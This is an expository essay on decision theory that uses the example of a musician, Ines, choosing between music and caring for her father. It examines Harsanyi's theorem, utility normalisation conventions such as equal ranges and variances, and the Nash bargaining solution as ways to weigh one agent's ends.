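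*Harsanyi's trick* recommends Gérard Debreu's 1960 theorem as a better argument for adding utilities. The theorem doesn't involve lotteries. Its main premise is separability: if two options serve one end equally well, how well they serve it must not affect how they rank against each other. With some further assumptions, it follows that the agent ranks sure options by a sum, though possibly a sum of transformed utilities.

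Ines's product rule fits this weaker result. It ranks sure options exactly as the sum log(10 + music) + log(10 + care) does, but the expected value of that sum doesn't match her preferences between lotteries. As Pitis explains, Harsanyi's theorem allows only linear transformations, because it requires every scale, including the overall one, to rank lotteries by expected value. Separability is much easier to accept for ends than Pareto indifference over lotteries, but it is less useful to Ines because she would still need to find the right transformations.

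### Whether the utilities measure how well an end is served

Even if Ines accepts all three premises, the numbers she adds may not measure how fully each option serves each of her ends. Suppose we could measure that independently, as a percentage.

| Option | Music served | Care served |
|---|---|---|
| Tour | 100% | 0% |
| Local residency | 81% | 9% |
| Full-time care | 0% | 100% |

Her utilities of 10, 9 and 3 are the square roots of these percentages, so each end's utility function is risk-averse. Judged by music alone, the residency for certain is better than a gamble with an 85 per cent chance of the tour and a 15 per cent chance of no music, although the gamble gives a higher percentage on average. If Ines adds utilities with *r* = 1, the residency beats the tour by 12 to 10. If she adds the percentages, it loses by 90 to 100, and no positive weights on the percentages would make it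 the best option, because the residency would beat the tour only if care had more than twice the weight of music, and would beat full-time care only if care had less weight than music.

Amartya Sen raised this objection to Harsanyi in the 1970s. Harsanyi had shown that social welfare was a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but Sen saw no obligation to measure a person's welfare with those numbers. Harsanyi replied that Sen accepted the formula and only wanted to disguise it, which he called a "cumbersome camouflage operation". John Weymark developed Sen's objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991).

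Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen that utilitarianism needs an extra premise, but they think the theorem is still important because it links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. In Ines's case, the square roots mean that a percentage point adds more utility to a badly served end than to a well-served one, so aversion to risk within each end becomes a reason to spread fulfilment across the ends.

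Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She tentatively concludes that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. In one of her comparisons, a removal worker asks whether a box that is "twice as big" needs a door twice as wide. Everyone can tell which of two cubic boxes is bigger, but "twice as big" might refer to side length, face area or volume, and the question has no answer until someone picks one. Similarly, people could say that one life was better than another without having settled what would make it twice as good. On her account, Harsanyi picked one reasonable meaning and proved that, given his premises, a weighted form of utilitarianism is true on that meaning.

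John Broome offers some reason to prefer this meaning. If an even chance of the best and worst outcomes is as good as a middling outcome for certain, the difference in value between the best and the middling outcome seems to equal the difference between the middling and the worst. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't think it settles the normative dispute.

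The objection matters less for Ines than for utilitarianism. Harsanyi wanted to defend a doctrine about welfare, so it mattered whether he was adding up welfare. Ines wants to choose a job, and if the premises hold, the weighted sum of utilities represents her overall ranking whether or not it adds up degrees of fulfilment. Greaves's reply also fits ends such as making good music, where it is unclear what else "twice as well served" could mean. It fits less well where there is an obvious independent quantity, such as years of healthy life. In practice, Ines might mistakenly settle on a ratio while thinking about percentages and then apply it to the utilities. If she judged that full care and full music matter equally, the tour and full-time care would tie for first on one scale, but the residency would come first on the other.

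### What the theorem leaves open

Every positive ratio satisfies all three premises, so each of Ines's offers is the right choice for some agent with her ends. The proof also derives the weights from an overall ranking. If Ines already knew that she was indifferent between the tour and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the residency and a 0.2 chance of full-time care, she could calculate that *r* is 7/11. But she is looking for a rule because she doesn't yet have an overall ranking.

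Commentators disagree about whether the theorem involves comparisons between people's welfare. Broome held that it presupposes them, and Richard Jeffrey held that one can derive them from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Harsanyi and Jacob Nebel that the theorem neither presupposes nor yields such comparisons. On their reading, the weights convert each person's utility into overall utility, and adding the unconverted numbers would make as little sense as adding lengths to masses. Calling the sum unweighted doesn't remove the need for conversion, since one can absorb any weights into the choice of units for each person's utility.

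For people, a principle of impartiality can fill the gap. On this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being, and this is enough to put everyone's utility on the same scale. Harsanyi had a second argument for equal treatment, in which an observer chooses with an equal chance of taking anyone's place. Neither argument applies to ends, because swapping the levels of music and care makes sense only if they already share a scale, and no observer could find out what it is like to be Ines's interest in music. She also has no duty to be impartial between her ends. Other methods set the weights by equalising some feature of the utility scales, but Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, warns that with separate agents this can leave one of them worse off than with no compromise.

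Once Ines has a ratio, it applies to every choice. Pitis emphasises that the weights can't vary with the situation while the rankings stay the same. She can't count care double on days when her father is lonely, unless the utilities for care already reflect his loneliness. Fixed weights are useful because shifting weights could lead her to give up music for care in one choice and care for music in another, and end up with less of both.

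If the ends change, the theorem no longer requires Ines to keep the old ratio. Weymark describes Harsanyi's results as single-profile, meaning that they concern one fixed set of individual preferences. Suppose Ines comes to value her father's independence more than her own presence, so that, judged by care alone, the residency is now worth 6 instead of 3. The three premises can hold with one ratio before the change and a completely different one after it. It isn't even clear what keeping the same ratio would mean. The 10 for full-time care marks the best of the three options both before and after, but the ranking of lotteries by care has changed, and the premises don't imply that the new 10 is worth as much as the old one.

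## Where the weights between ends come from

If Ines doubles every number in the care column and adds the columns with equal weights, full-time care gets 20, the residency 15 and the tour 10. The residency no longer wins, even though the doubled numbers rank lotteries by care in the same order as before. A weight of 1 on care therefore has no definite meaning until the unit of care is specified.

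Adding a constant to a column moves its zero point but doesn't change the ranking, because all three totals rise equally. Pettigrew shows that this holds only if the same ends or selves are counted whatever the agent chooses. Police work would give Aneri a later self with different values, so moving that self's zero point would change the total for police work but not for conservation work. Ines keeps both ends whichever offer she takes, so she needs to fix only the units.

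### Asking the agent

Decision analysts usually get the weights by questioning the agent, and the standard method comes from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. For Ines, it uses two imaginary lives, one with as much music as the tour and as much care as full-time care, at (10, 10), and one with neither, at (0, 0). The analyst asks Ines what *p* would make a gamble with chance *p* of the first life, and otherwise the second, exactly as good as the tour for certain. If her overall utility is a weighted sum, *p* is music's share of the total weight, and *r*, the weight on care divided by the weight on music, is (1 − *p*)/*p*.

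The same question about full-time care gives care's share. The two shares should add up to 1 if a weighted sum fits her, so the questions also test that formula. If she answers 1/3 both times, it doesn't fit. Someone who values music plus care plus a tenth of their product would give those answers if either end alone were worth 10, because the full life would then be worth 30.

Ines doesn't have to be very precise, because any *p* between about 0.44 and 0.75 leads to the residency. But if she can only say that *p* is between 0.4 and 0.5, *r* could be anywhere from 1 to 1.5, and she can't tell whether to take the residency or care for her father full-time.

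Her answers are parts of an overall ranking, so this method, like Harsanyi's proof, can't give her weights if she has no ranking at all. But she may have a partial one. She might be unable to compare whole careers, yet know that she would only just be willing to give up one rehearsal a week for one more evening with her father. If the rehearsal is worth 0.6 units of music and the evening 0.5 units of care, *r* is 1.2, and she should take the residency.

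Her choice depends heavily on that small judgement, though. If the evening is worth 0.45 units instead, *r* is 1.33 and she should give up music altogether. She also has to compare definite amounts, because "Is care more important than music?" has no clear answer without an amount of each.

Some evidence about the weights may come from outside the overall ranking. Pettigrew treats the strength of a desire as a real psychological quantity that affects how much risk a person will take, how strongly she hopes, and how disappointed she is when she loses out. He quotes Harsanyi's remark that a man who risks his life escaping a despotic government in order to go to university must value education very highly. Ines could notice that missing a concert upsets her more than missing a visit home. This is weak evidence, because her disappointment can be out of proportion to what she values on reflection,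 and Pettigrew accepts that desires don't always have their usual effects.

### Equal ranges

If Ines has no trade-off judgements, a convention can fix the units using only the two utility functions. The simplest convention rescales each function so that the end's worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1. *Game Theory* (2015), an open-access textbook, proves that this is always possible. Adding the rescaled utilities is called relative utilitarianism. Doubling the care column now has no effect, because the rescaling undoes it. Both of Ines's columns run from 0 to 10, so *r* is 1 and the residency wins.

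The convention also determines *r* if her ends change. If the residency comes to be worth 6 for care instead of 3, *r* stays at 1, because the distance from the worst to the best option for care counts the same as before.

Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave axioms for relative utilitarianism in 1999. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, reach it by a simpler route that starts from Arrow's theorem. They write about a planner and a group of people, and impose these axioms:

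- The planner's ranking follows expected utility and satisfies the Pareto condition.
- Anonymity: if two people exchanged preferences, the planner's ranking would stay the same.
- The ranking of the options on a menu doesn't depend on preferences about options that aren't on it.
- Removing an option from the menu doesn't change how the planner ranks the others, provided that the removed option is "comparable". An option is comparable if each person finds some lottery over the remaining options exactly as good, though it may be a different lottery for each person.

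If there are enough possible options (eight is enough for two people), the only rule that satisfies all the axioms is to rescale each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 over the menu and then add them. Without the proviso in the last axiom, no rule would satisfy them all.

Ines's case shows how the proof works. If her only offers were the tour and full-time care, each would be best for one end and worst for the other. Exchanging music's and care's preferences would then have the same effect as exchanging the names of the two offers. By anonymity, the first exchange makes no difference, and Peitler and Schlag derive from their axioms that the second makes none either. Ines must therefore be indifferent between the two offers. The residency is comparable, because for music it is as good as one lottery over the other offers, and for care it is as good as another. Adding it back therefore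 leaves the tour and full-time care tied. With 10 units on each side, they tie only if *r* is 1.

The equal weights come mostly from the anonymity axiom. Among people, anonymity expresses impartiality, but for Ines it amounts to assuming that all of the music on offer matters exactly as much as all of the care, and she was trying to find out whether it does. If she would pick full-time care over the tour when those were her only offers, she rejects the axiom, and Harsanyi's premises allow that.

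Dhillon and Mertens use a weaker axiom about which options make no difference. As Peitler and Schlag explain, it covers an option only if everybody is indifferent between that option and the same lottery over the others. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, points out that axioms for relative utilitarianism, unlike Harsanyi's premises, can connect the overall rankings for different sets of individual preferences.

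### Equal variances

The range is only one measure of spread. Amartya Sen argued in 1970 that it is just as symmetrical to set the worst option at 0 and make the utilities of all the options add up to 1. For Ines's three offers, this gives an *r* of 19/13, or about 1.46, so she goes home to full-time care. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't equalise the distance from the average to the maximum instead. That makes *r* about 0.65, so she takes the residency.

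Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, think the choice is less arbitrary than this suggests. They are mainly concerned with someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, and they want theories in which she has equal credence to have "equal say". Sen's and Sepielli's conventions fail this test because they treat a theory differently from the same theory turned upside down. If a theory puts most options near the top of its scale and a few far below, Sen's convention favours the upside-down version and Sepielli's favours the original. Music and care are roughly such a pair, since the residency is near the top for music and nearer the bottom for care.

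Equal ranges pass that test but give too much weight to theories that sort acts into only two levels. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She gives the other 1 per cent to an absolutist theory that classes nearly every act as either permitted or forbidden, and that forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Equal ranges make the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so she must not lie. An end can also have only two levels. If Ines wants for its own sake never to miss her father's birthday, each option either fully meets that end or fully fails it, and equal ranges would give it a great deal of influence over her diary.

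Cotton-Barratt and colleagues equalise the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. One of their arguments treats a utility function as a point in space with one coordinate per option, so three options give a three-dimensional space. A function that gives every option the same number has no influence on the choice, so they measure a function's influence by its distance from the nearest function of that kind. With ordinary straight-line distance, equal influence means equal variance. Adding up the differences along each coordinate instead leads to equal average distances from the median, and taking only the largest difference leads back to equal ranges. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that this argument alone doesn't establish equal variances.

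Their other argument borrows from the study of voting power. It assumes complete uncertainty about how the agent divides her credence among theories. A tiny increase in her credence in any theory should then improve the expected decision by the same amount, as measured by that theory. They prove that only giving the theories equal variances achieves this. Counting only how often the extra credence changes the decision, and not how much the change matters, leads to a different measure of spread, the average difference between two options. Ines has no credences to increase, but she could apply the same argument to the weights on her ends.

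For her three offers, equal variances make *r* about 1.07, and the residency again ranks first. But *r* depends on how she counts her options. If ten near-identical ensembles offered her residencies instead of one, *r* would rise to about 1.16.

### An offer that Ines would never accept

Another job offer for Ines shows a weakness in all these conventions. Option E is a factory job abroad that would ruin her hearing, worth −30 for music and 0 for care. It is worse for music than every other option and no better for care than any of them, so the Pareto condition rules it out, but it still changes the spread of the music column.

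| Feature equalised | *r* without E | Choice | *r* with E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | Residency | 4 | Full-time care |
| Variance | 1.07 | Residency | 3.97 | Full-time care |
| Average distance from median | 1 | Residency | 3.77 | Full-time care |
| Average minus minimum (Sen) | 1.46 | Full-time care | 8.38 | Full-time care |
| Maximum minus average (Sepielli) | 0.65 | Residency | 1.89 | Full-time care |

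With equal ranges, the 40 units of music between the factory and the tour now count for as much as the 10 units of care between the tour and full-time care. The nine units of music she would lose by giving up the residency are now less than a quarter of the music scale. The offer of the factory job, which would have been terrible for music, therefore leads Ines to abandon music.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a similar example about moral theories. Abdullah runs a grant programme and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

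| Proposal | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also harms some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah gives the theories equal credence and equal ranges, the disease project wins when the rat experiments aren't on the list. Adding them widens the range on the all-species theory from 10 to 70, and the cash transfers win instead. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it very plausible that Abdullah should choose among the first three proposals as he would have if the fourth had never arrived.

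Their remedy is to measure spread only among options on the Pareto frontier. This excludes the rat experiments and the factory job, so *r* returns to 1 with equal ranges and 1.07 with equal variances. But bad options on the frontier can still affect the weights. Suppose the factory is near home and its wages would pay for slightly better care than Ines could give by herself, so that the job is worth (−30, 10.1). No other option is as good for care, so the job is on the frontier. Equal ranges now make *r* about 3.96, and Ines gives up music for full-time care. The factory job has again decided her choice between the other options, even though it scores only about a quarter as much as full-time care.

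Peitler and Schlag don't mind this sort of dependence, because they think context matters. They use Sen's example of a guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. The second apple changes what taking an apple means, because taking one no longer leaves the others without any. But the factory job doesn't change what it would be like to take the residency or stay at home.

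They also use an example from David Pearce. Four children prefer an outcome in which they get 1,001 toys to one in which they get 1,000, but a fifth child dies in the first outcome and is cured in the second. Comparing the extra toy each of the four would get with that same child's own death shows how little the toy matters. This works because we already believe that dying is about equally bad for each child. Ines has no comparable reason to believe that her ruined hearing is as far from the tour as full-time care is from no care, so the example doesn't show that the factory job puts the loss of a career in perspective. If the list includes a disaster for music, it should presumably include one for care.

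### Counting every possible option

That suggests measuring spread over everything that could happen, not just the current offers. Dhillon and Mertens axiomatised this version, and Peitler and Schlag's second theorem also supports it. Preferences about options outside the menu can then affect the ranking, but removing an option from the menu never changes how the others compare. In an earlier version of *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2023) suggest measuring over the menu when outside options matter, as in bargaining, and over all possible options when a comparison needs context.

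Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also prefer to consider options beyond the menu. One reason is their proof that any convention of this type produces cycles if it starts afresh with each menu. With Ines's three orchestras, if she compares two cities at a time, each end's better city gets 1 and the other gets 0, so a city's total is the number of ends that favour it. This is majority rule, which leads to the same cycle as before.

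Their other reason is that some decisions matter more for one end than for another. When Ines buys violin strings, the cheaper set might leave a few euros for her father. If both ends were scaled to the same range over the strings on offer, those few euros would count as much as the whole difference in sound.

But a list of everything possible needs a boundary. If Ines includes the factory abroad at −30 for music and an equally remote case of neglect at −30 for care, both ranges are 40 and *r* is 1. If the worst neglect she can think of is at −120, care's range is 130, *r* falls to about 0.31, and she goes on tour. The worse the fates she imagines for her father, the less she should care for him, which is absurd. Pettigrew makes a similar objection with the example of Michael, who keeps imagining worse tortures and more monstrous lives. Each new horror becomes the bottom of his scale and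 raises the utility of a lemon ice cream, though he doesn't want the ice cream any more than before.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues partly answer this by averaging the spread over the decisions the agent might face, using the probabilities she would have given them before she had any evidence. Outlandish disasters then count for little if she is very unlikely to face a choice involving them. But hardly anyone could work out such an average. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are offering a standard for correct decisions, not a procedure for making them. This is a serious drawback for Ines, who wants a rule that will help her choose.

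*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked with the three authors on these conventions, says that the search for a principled convention failed in a certain sense. Ines can avoid option E's influence more simply if she has her own trade-off judgement. If she would give up at most 1.2 units of music for one unit of care, that is still true after the factory writes to her.

### Weights for earlier and later selves

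Combining the utilities of a person's selves at different times raises the same problem of units, as well as the problem of how much weight each self should have. Pettigrew looks for a common scale first and then considers the weights. He rejects setting the scale by giving every self's utilities the same range, and relies instead on the person's own ability to compare differences in utility. For example, Aneri might now prefer police work with chocolate ice cream to police work with vanilla. She might also judge that becoming a police officer would raise the value she puts on the chocolate outcome by as much as she now values it above the vanilla one. Two judgements of this type fix both the unit and the zero point.

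In the second half of his book, which is about the weights, he asks whether a present self has obligations to past selves it has benefited from, and whether nearer future selves should count for more than distant ones. Neither consideration applies easily to ends. Ines holds both ends now, so neither is nearer in time, and if she owes anything for her years of practice, she owes it to her younger self rather than to music.

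Peitler and Schlag show what happens if selves are given equal ranges anyway. Suppose a retired woman has to divide her savings between two years, and the utility of a year's spending is its square root. In the first year she cares about both years equally, and in the second she no longer cares what she spent in the first. Her first self would like to split the money evenly, and her second self would like to have all of it. Rescaling each self's utility to run from 0 to 1 and adding them up gives her about 15 per cent of the money in the first year and 85 per cent in the second. The second year gets more because both selves care about it. Peitler and Schlag say that this result depends on the assumption that people are indifferent to their past consumption, and leave open whether that is plausible.

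### Whether ends are easier to compare than people

There is a good case that one person's ends are easier to compare than different people's interests. Economists find comparisons between people difficult because, as Pettigrew puts it, nobody can see inside anybody else's mind. Ines's desires for music and for her father's care are both in her own mind, and she makes small trade-offs between them every week. Pettigrew suspects that it is easier on average to empathise with one's other selves than with other people, though he adds that this fails in the hardest cases, such as imagining oneself as a parent. Ines doesn't face that difficulty, because she already wants both things.

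The objection is that there may be nothing to compare. Two people each have feelings and a welfare, so there is plausibly a fact about which of them minds a loss more, even if no one can discover it. Ends such as music and care have no feelings or welfare of their own. Ines could compare only how much she wants various amounts of each, and if she is undecided about that, further reflection may not help. On this view, she can easily compare her ends if she already has a preference, but can't compare them otherwise.

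Each answer seems right for different decisions. Ines can probably compare a rehearsal with an evening at home, but she may have no view on how to weigh a career against her father's last years. The weighted sum lets her extend the first comparison to the second, but only if she trusts her utility scales to hold when the stakes are that much larger.

If Ines has no judgement to carry over, she could still use a convention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that their convention might help with incommensurable goods, as when a government has to weigh people's well-being against environmental damage and wants to give each equal consideration. The government may want this out of fairness to the people who care about each. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. Ines can't be unfair to music either, and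 she might simply want her father to count for more.

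## The Nash bargaining solution applied to one agent's ends

Nash's rule doesn't need an exchange rate between music and care. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) studied two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way and have to agree on one. He assumed that they are highly rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. Each person's gain is the utility she gets from an agreement minus the utility she would get without one. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains.

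In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything but the box and gets everything but the hat. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would fall to 56. Bill's gain can't be compared with Jack's, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary.

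To measure gains for Ines's ends, we need a disagreement point, which is the pair of utilities that results if there is no compromise. Suppose it is (0, 0), with no music and no care. None of her offers gives (0, 0), but she could reach it by turning them all down and leaving her father to cope alone. A different disagreement point can change the result.

A lottery that gives the residency with probability *t* and full-time care otherwise is worth 9*t* for music and 10 − 7*t* for care. The product of the gains, 9*t*(10 − 7*t*), is 0 for full-time care and 27 for the residency. It peaks at about 32.1 when *t* is 5/7, which gives 6.43 for music and 5.00 for care. In lotteries between the tour and the residency, the product rises as the residency becomes more likely, so it never exceeds 27.

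Ines should therefore take the residency with probability 5/7 and care for her father full-time with probability 2/7. The 6.43 and 5.00 are averages, and she has a 2/7 chance of giving up music altogether. Nash allowed for this, noting that a fair bargain might be to let chance decide who gains. But the rule ranks the lottery strictly above both of its possible outcomes. Peitler (2024) points out in *Rational Bargaining* that no one who follows expected utility theory can do this.

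### What the axioms mean for ends

Nash derived the product from four axioms. He numbered three of them and built the freedom of units into his description of the problem.

- Pareto efficiency: the solution is never a point that both ends could improve on.
- Symmetry: if the feasible set looks the same when music and care trade places, both ends gain equally.
- Freedom of units: multiplying all of one end's gains by a positive number makes no difference to what Ines chooses.
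- Contraction consistency: removing options that Ines would not have chosen leaves her choice unchanged.

The rule is attractive for ends because its result doesn't depend on the units used for each end's utilities. If Ines doubles care's utilities, the product doubles at every value of *t* and still peaks at 5/7. When she added the columns with equal weights, the same change took her from the residency to full-time care. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) explains this with a picture in which the product is the area of a rectangle with one corner at the disagreement point and the opposite corner on the frontier. Stretching an axis multiplies the area of every such rectangle by the same number, so the largest one stays the largest.

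Nash requires Pareto efficiency, which seems harmless, but he also treats two prospects as equivalent whenever they give both parties the same utilities. Harsanyi's premises imply the same equivalence. This is a problem if music and care are each worth more to Ines when she has the other as well, and multiplying the utilities instead of adding them doesn't solve it.

Nash said that symmetry expresses equal bargaining skill, but ends have no bargaining skill. For Ines, symmetry means giving her ends equal influence when the options don't distinguish between them. If her only offers were the tour and full-time care, she would have to toss a fair coin. She can reject symmetry, as she can reject the anonymity axiom behind relative utilitarianism, because her father may matter more to her.

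Nash defended contraction consistency by arguing that if two people would agree on a certain bargain when many were possible, they should be willing to rule out some of the others in advance. This is plausible for Ines, because if the tour is cancelled, she has no obvious reason to change a lottery that never included it. Adding the factory job abroad, at (−30, 0), doesn't change the lottery either, provided that the disagreement point stays where it is. By contrast, adding the same job made her give up music when she equalised the ranges of her utilities.

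Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that a person's level of aspiration might matter. Someone who could have hoped for more may have a claim to more, even if her best option was never a realistic outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this point has about as much merit for moral theories as for people. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) weakens the axiom so that the solution can respond to changes in the level of aspiration. In Ines's case, the tour could be worth anything up to 12.86 for music without affecting Nash's solution. Ines might think that a much better tour is a reason to keep more music in her life, even though music itself can't have a grievance.

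### Why the axioms lead to a product

The proof starts with a change of units, dividing music's utilities by 6.43 and care's by 5 so that the point with the highest product becomes (1, 1). The tour is then worth (1.56, 0), the residency (1.4, 0.6) and full-time care (0, 2).

No feasible point now has gains that add up to more than 2. Near (1, 1), a small change in either gain changes the product by almost the same amount, so if some feasible point had gains that added up to more than 2, Ines could raise the product above 1 by mixing a small chance of that point into her lottery. This is impossible because 1 is the maximum.

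All her options therefore lie in the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If she could have any point in the triangle, the solution would be (1, 1). The triangle is symmetric, so the solution must give both ends equal gains, and (1, 1) is the only equal-gain point for which no other point is better for both ends. Since (1, 1) is one of her actual options, contraction consistency implies that it is still the solution when the unavailable points are removed. In the original units, that is (6.43, 5.00).

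Nash drew a large square instead of a triangle, but the steps are the same, and they work for other feasible sets too. The proof depends mostly on contraction consistency, which extends the obvious answer for a symmetric set to an asymmetric subset. Anyone who thinks that the removed options matter can reject the proof at that step.

### Unequal powers

If Ines drops symmetry, she can raise each end's gain to a power before multiplying. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed this version in 1972, and Ehud Kalai in 1977. She can always scale the powers to add up to 1. If music has a power of 2/3 and care 1/3, the product is highest when *t* is 20/21, and the ends get (8.57, 3.33).

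Matveenko, in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights, and Implementation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, proves a geometric result that makes the powers easier to interpret. The line from full-time care through the residency, if extended, meets the music axis at 12.86, which is how much music Ines would have if she could keep trading away care at the same rate until none was left. The solution gives music a share of the 12.86 equal to its power and care a share of 10 equal to its own, so with equal powers it is halfway along the extended line. This holds as long as the result lies between full-time care and the residency. As music's power rises further, the solution first stays at the residency and then moves towards the tour.

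| Music's power | Ines's choice | Music | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Residency 10/21, full-time care 11/21 | 4.29 | 6.67 |
| 1/2 | Residency 5/7, full-time care 2/7 | 6.43 | 5.00 |
| 2/3 | Residency 20/21, full-time care 1/21 | 8.57 | 3.33 |
| 0.8 | Residency for certain | 9.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.95 | Residency 1/2, tour 1/2 | 9.50 | 1.50 |

Ines takes the residency for certain only if music's bargaining power is between 0.7 and 0.9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's middle option, at (0.7, 0.7), wins whenever music's power is between 0.3 and 0.7, which includes the case of equal powers. The residency doesn't win in that case because it does too little for care.

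### The weights implied by the product

If the powers are equal, a small percentage rise in one gain makes up for an equal percentage fall in the other. Near the solution, Nash's rule therefore works like a weighted sum in which each end's weight is one divided by its gain. Ines's weights are 1/6.43 for music and 1/5 for care, so *r*, the ratio of care's weight to music's, is 9/7. At that ratio, the residency, full-time care and every lottery between them tie under the weighted sum, and Nash's rule picks one of those lotteries.

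With unequal powers, each weight is the end's power divided by its gain. Powers can also be found from weights. Any point on the frontier where both ends gain something has the highest weighted sum for some weights. Multiplying each weight by that end's gain, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives powers for which the point has the highest product of any point with the same weighted sum or a lower one. Every feasible point meets that condition, so Nash's rule with these powers selects the point. For example, the residency has the highest sum at *r* = 1, and its gains are 9 and 3, so powers of 0.75 and 0.25 select it. Until something fixes the powers, Nash's rule excludes no point on this part of the frontier, just as Harsanyi's theorem leaves every positive ratio open.

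Ines can't use the implied *r* as an exchange rate for her next decision, because it depends on which options she has. If someone else took the residency, the Nash solution with equal powers would be a coin toss between the tour and full-time care, at (5, 5), and *r* would fall from 9/7 to 1.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that if the implied weights set the units, the Nash point both maximises the sum of the gains and makes them equal. When Ines multiplies each gain there by its weight, both become 1, and their total is the highest available. According to Matveenko, Menahem Yaari later called these two criteria utilitarian and egalitarian. Meeting both criteria doesn't give Ines an independent reason to use these units, because she has to find the Nash point before she can work them out.

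Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, notes that with two parties, whatever the units, the Nash point lies on the stretch of the frontier from the point with the highest sum to the point with equal gains. In Ines's original units, the highest sum gives 9 for music, equal gains give 5.63, and Nash's solution gives 6.43. If she doubles care's units, the highest sum gives no music and equal gains give 7.83, so the two points switch sides, but Nash's solution stays at 6.43.

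This can fail with three parties. Suppose Ines has three offers that each serve only one of her ends, worth 10 for music, 6 for care and 1 for friendship. Maximising the sum selects the music offer, which leaves care with nothing, while equalising gains gives each end 0.79. Nash's solution gives each offer a one-third chance, so care gets 2, more than under either other rule.

### Where the powers come from

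In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, the agent raises each moral theory's gain to the power of her credence in that theory. The theorist chooses a disagreement point that makes the results sensible. Suppose there are only two options, each theory ranks a different one highest, and the disagreement point is the worst available result for each theory. The agent then chooses each option with a probability equal to her credence in the theory that ranks it highest.

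This limits the influence of an unlikely theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but knows that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. If she maximises expected moral value, even a tiny credence that they are sentient may commit her to spending almost all her time and money on them. If she instead uses Nash's rule in such a two-option choice, with a 1 per cent credence in the theory that favours helping insects, she has only a 1 per cent chance of spending so much on them. A less favourable disagreement point can raise that chance a great deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also aren't certain that Heiyau would be wrong to help the insects.

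They tentatively conclude that the bargaining approach is worse than at least one version of maximising expected moral value. One reason is that the product is the same for a gamble between extreme outcomes as for a safe compromise with the same expected utilities. The other is that the option the approach selects can depend on whether the agent considers several choices together or one at a time. Neither objection depends on the powers being credences, so both apply to Ines.

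Since Ines has no credences to use as powers, she could base the powers on how important she judges each end to be. Powers have an advantage over weights, because a power of 2/3 means the same thing in any units. To find music's power, she could imagine that her only offers are the tour and full-time care, and ask which chance of the tour would be the best compromise. But someone who follows expected utility would either want the offer she prefers for certain or, if she was indifferent between the two, find every chance equally good. The question helps only if Ines already thinks that a lottery can be better than both of its outcomes.

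The powers could also describe how much influence each end actually has. Among Matveenko's bargainers, power depends on things like access to the media and the skill of their image-makers. Within one person, an end's power might depend on how vivid it is in her mind. Ines may think about music constantly because she practises every day, and think about her father only when he rings. This difference might help to predict what she will do, but it doesn't show that music deserves more power.

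### Whether the ends could really bargain

Nash's axioms don't describe how people reach an agreement, and he and others later looked for negotiation procedures that would lead to his solution. In Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, two parties take turns making proposals, and the party that receives one can accept it or wait a round and make its own. Each round of waiting reduces what both eventually gain.

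Suppose two negotiators represent music and care, and each round of waiting reduces both sides' payoffs by 10 per cent. Neither has to offer the other more than the other could get by waiting, so each offers 90 per cent of what the other would get from its own proposal. Music's negotiator would propose (6.77, 4.74), and care's would propose (6.09, 5.26). The product of the two payoffs is the same in both proposals, and both proposals approach (6.43, 5.00) as the loss from waiting shrinks. As *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains, the outcome of alternating offers approaches the Nash solution as the parties become more patient.

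Music can't refuse an offer or wait for a better one, so Ines would have to invent a degree of patience for each end. She might base it on how much harm a delay would do. In the model, though, the side that loses more by waiting gets less. Her father needs help soon, while her career could probably survive a few months' delay, so care would have less bargaining power because it is more urgent. This is bad advice for Ines, although it is realistic for two firms, since a desperate firm often settles for a worse deal.

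*Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) describes another process, in which the players accept modest proposals until they have shared everything. Each player's bargaining power comes from their sensitivity to change. Ines might notice a small loss of music sooner than a small loss of care, but this could be because she has a trained ear rather than because music matters more to her.

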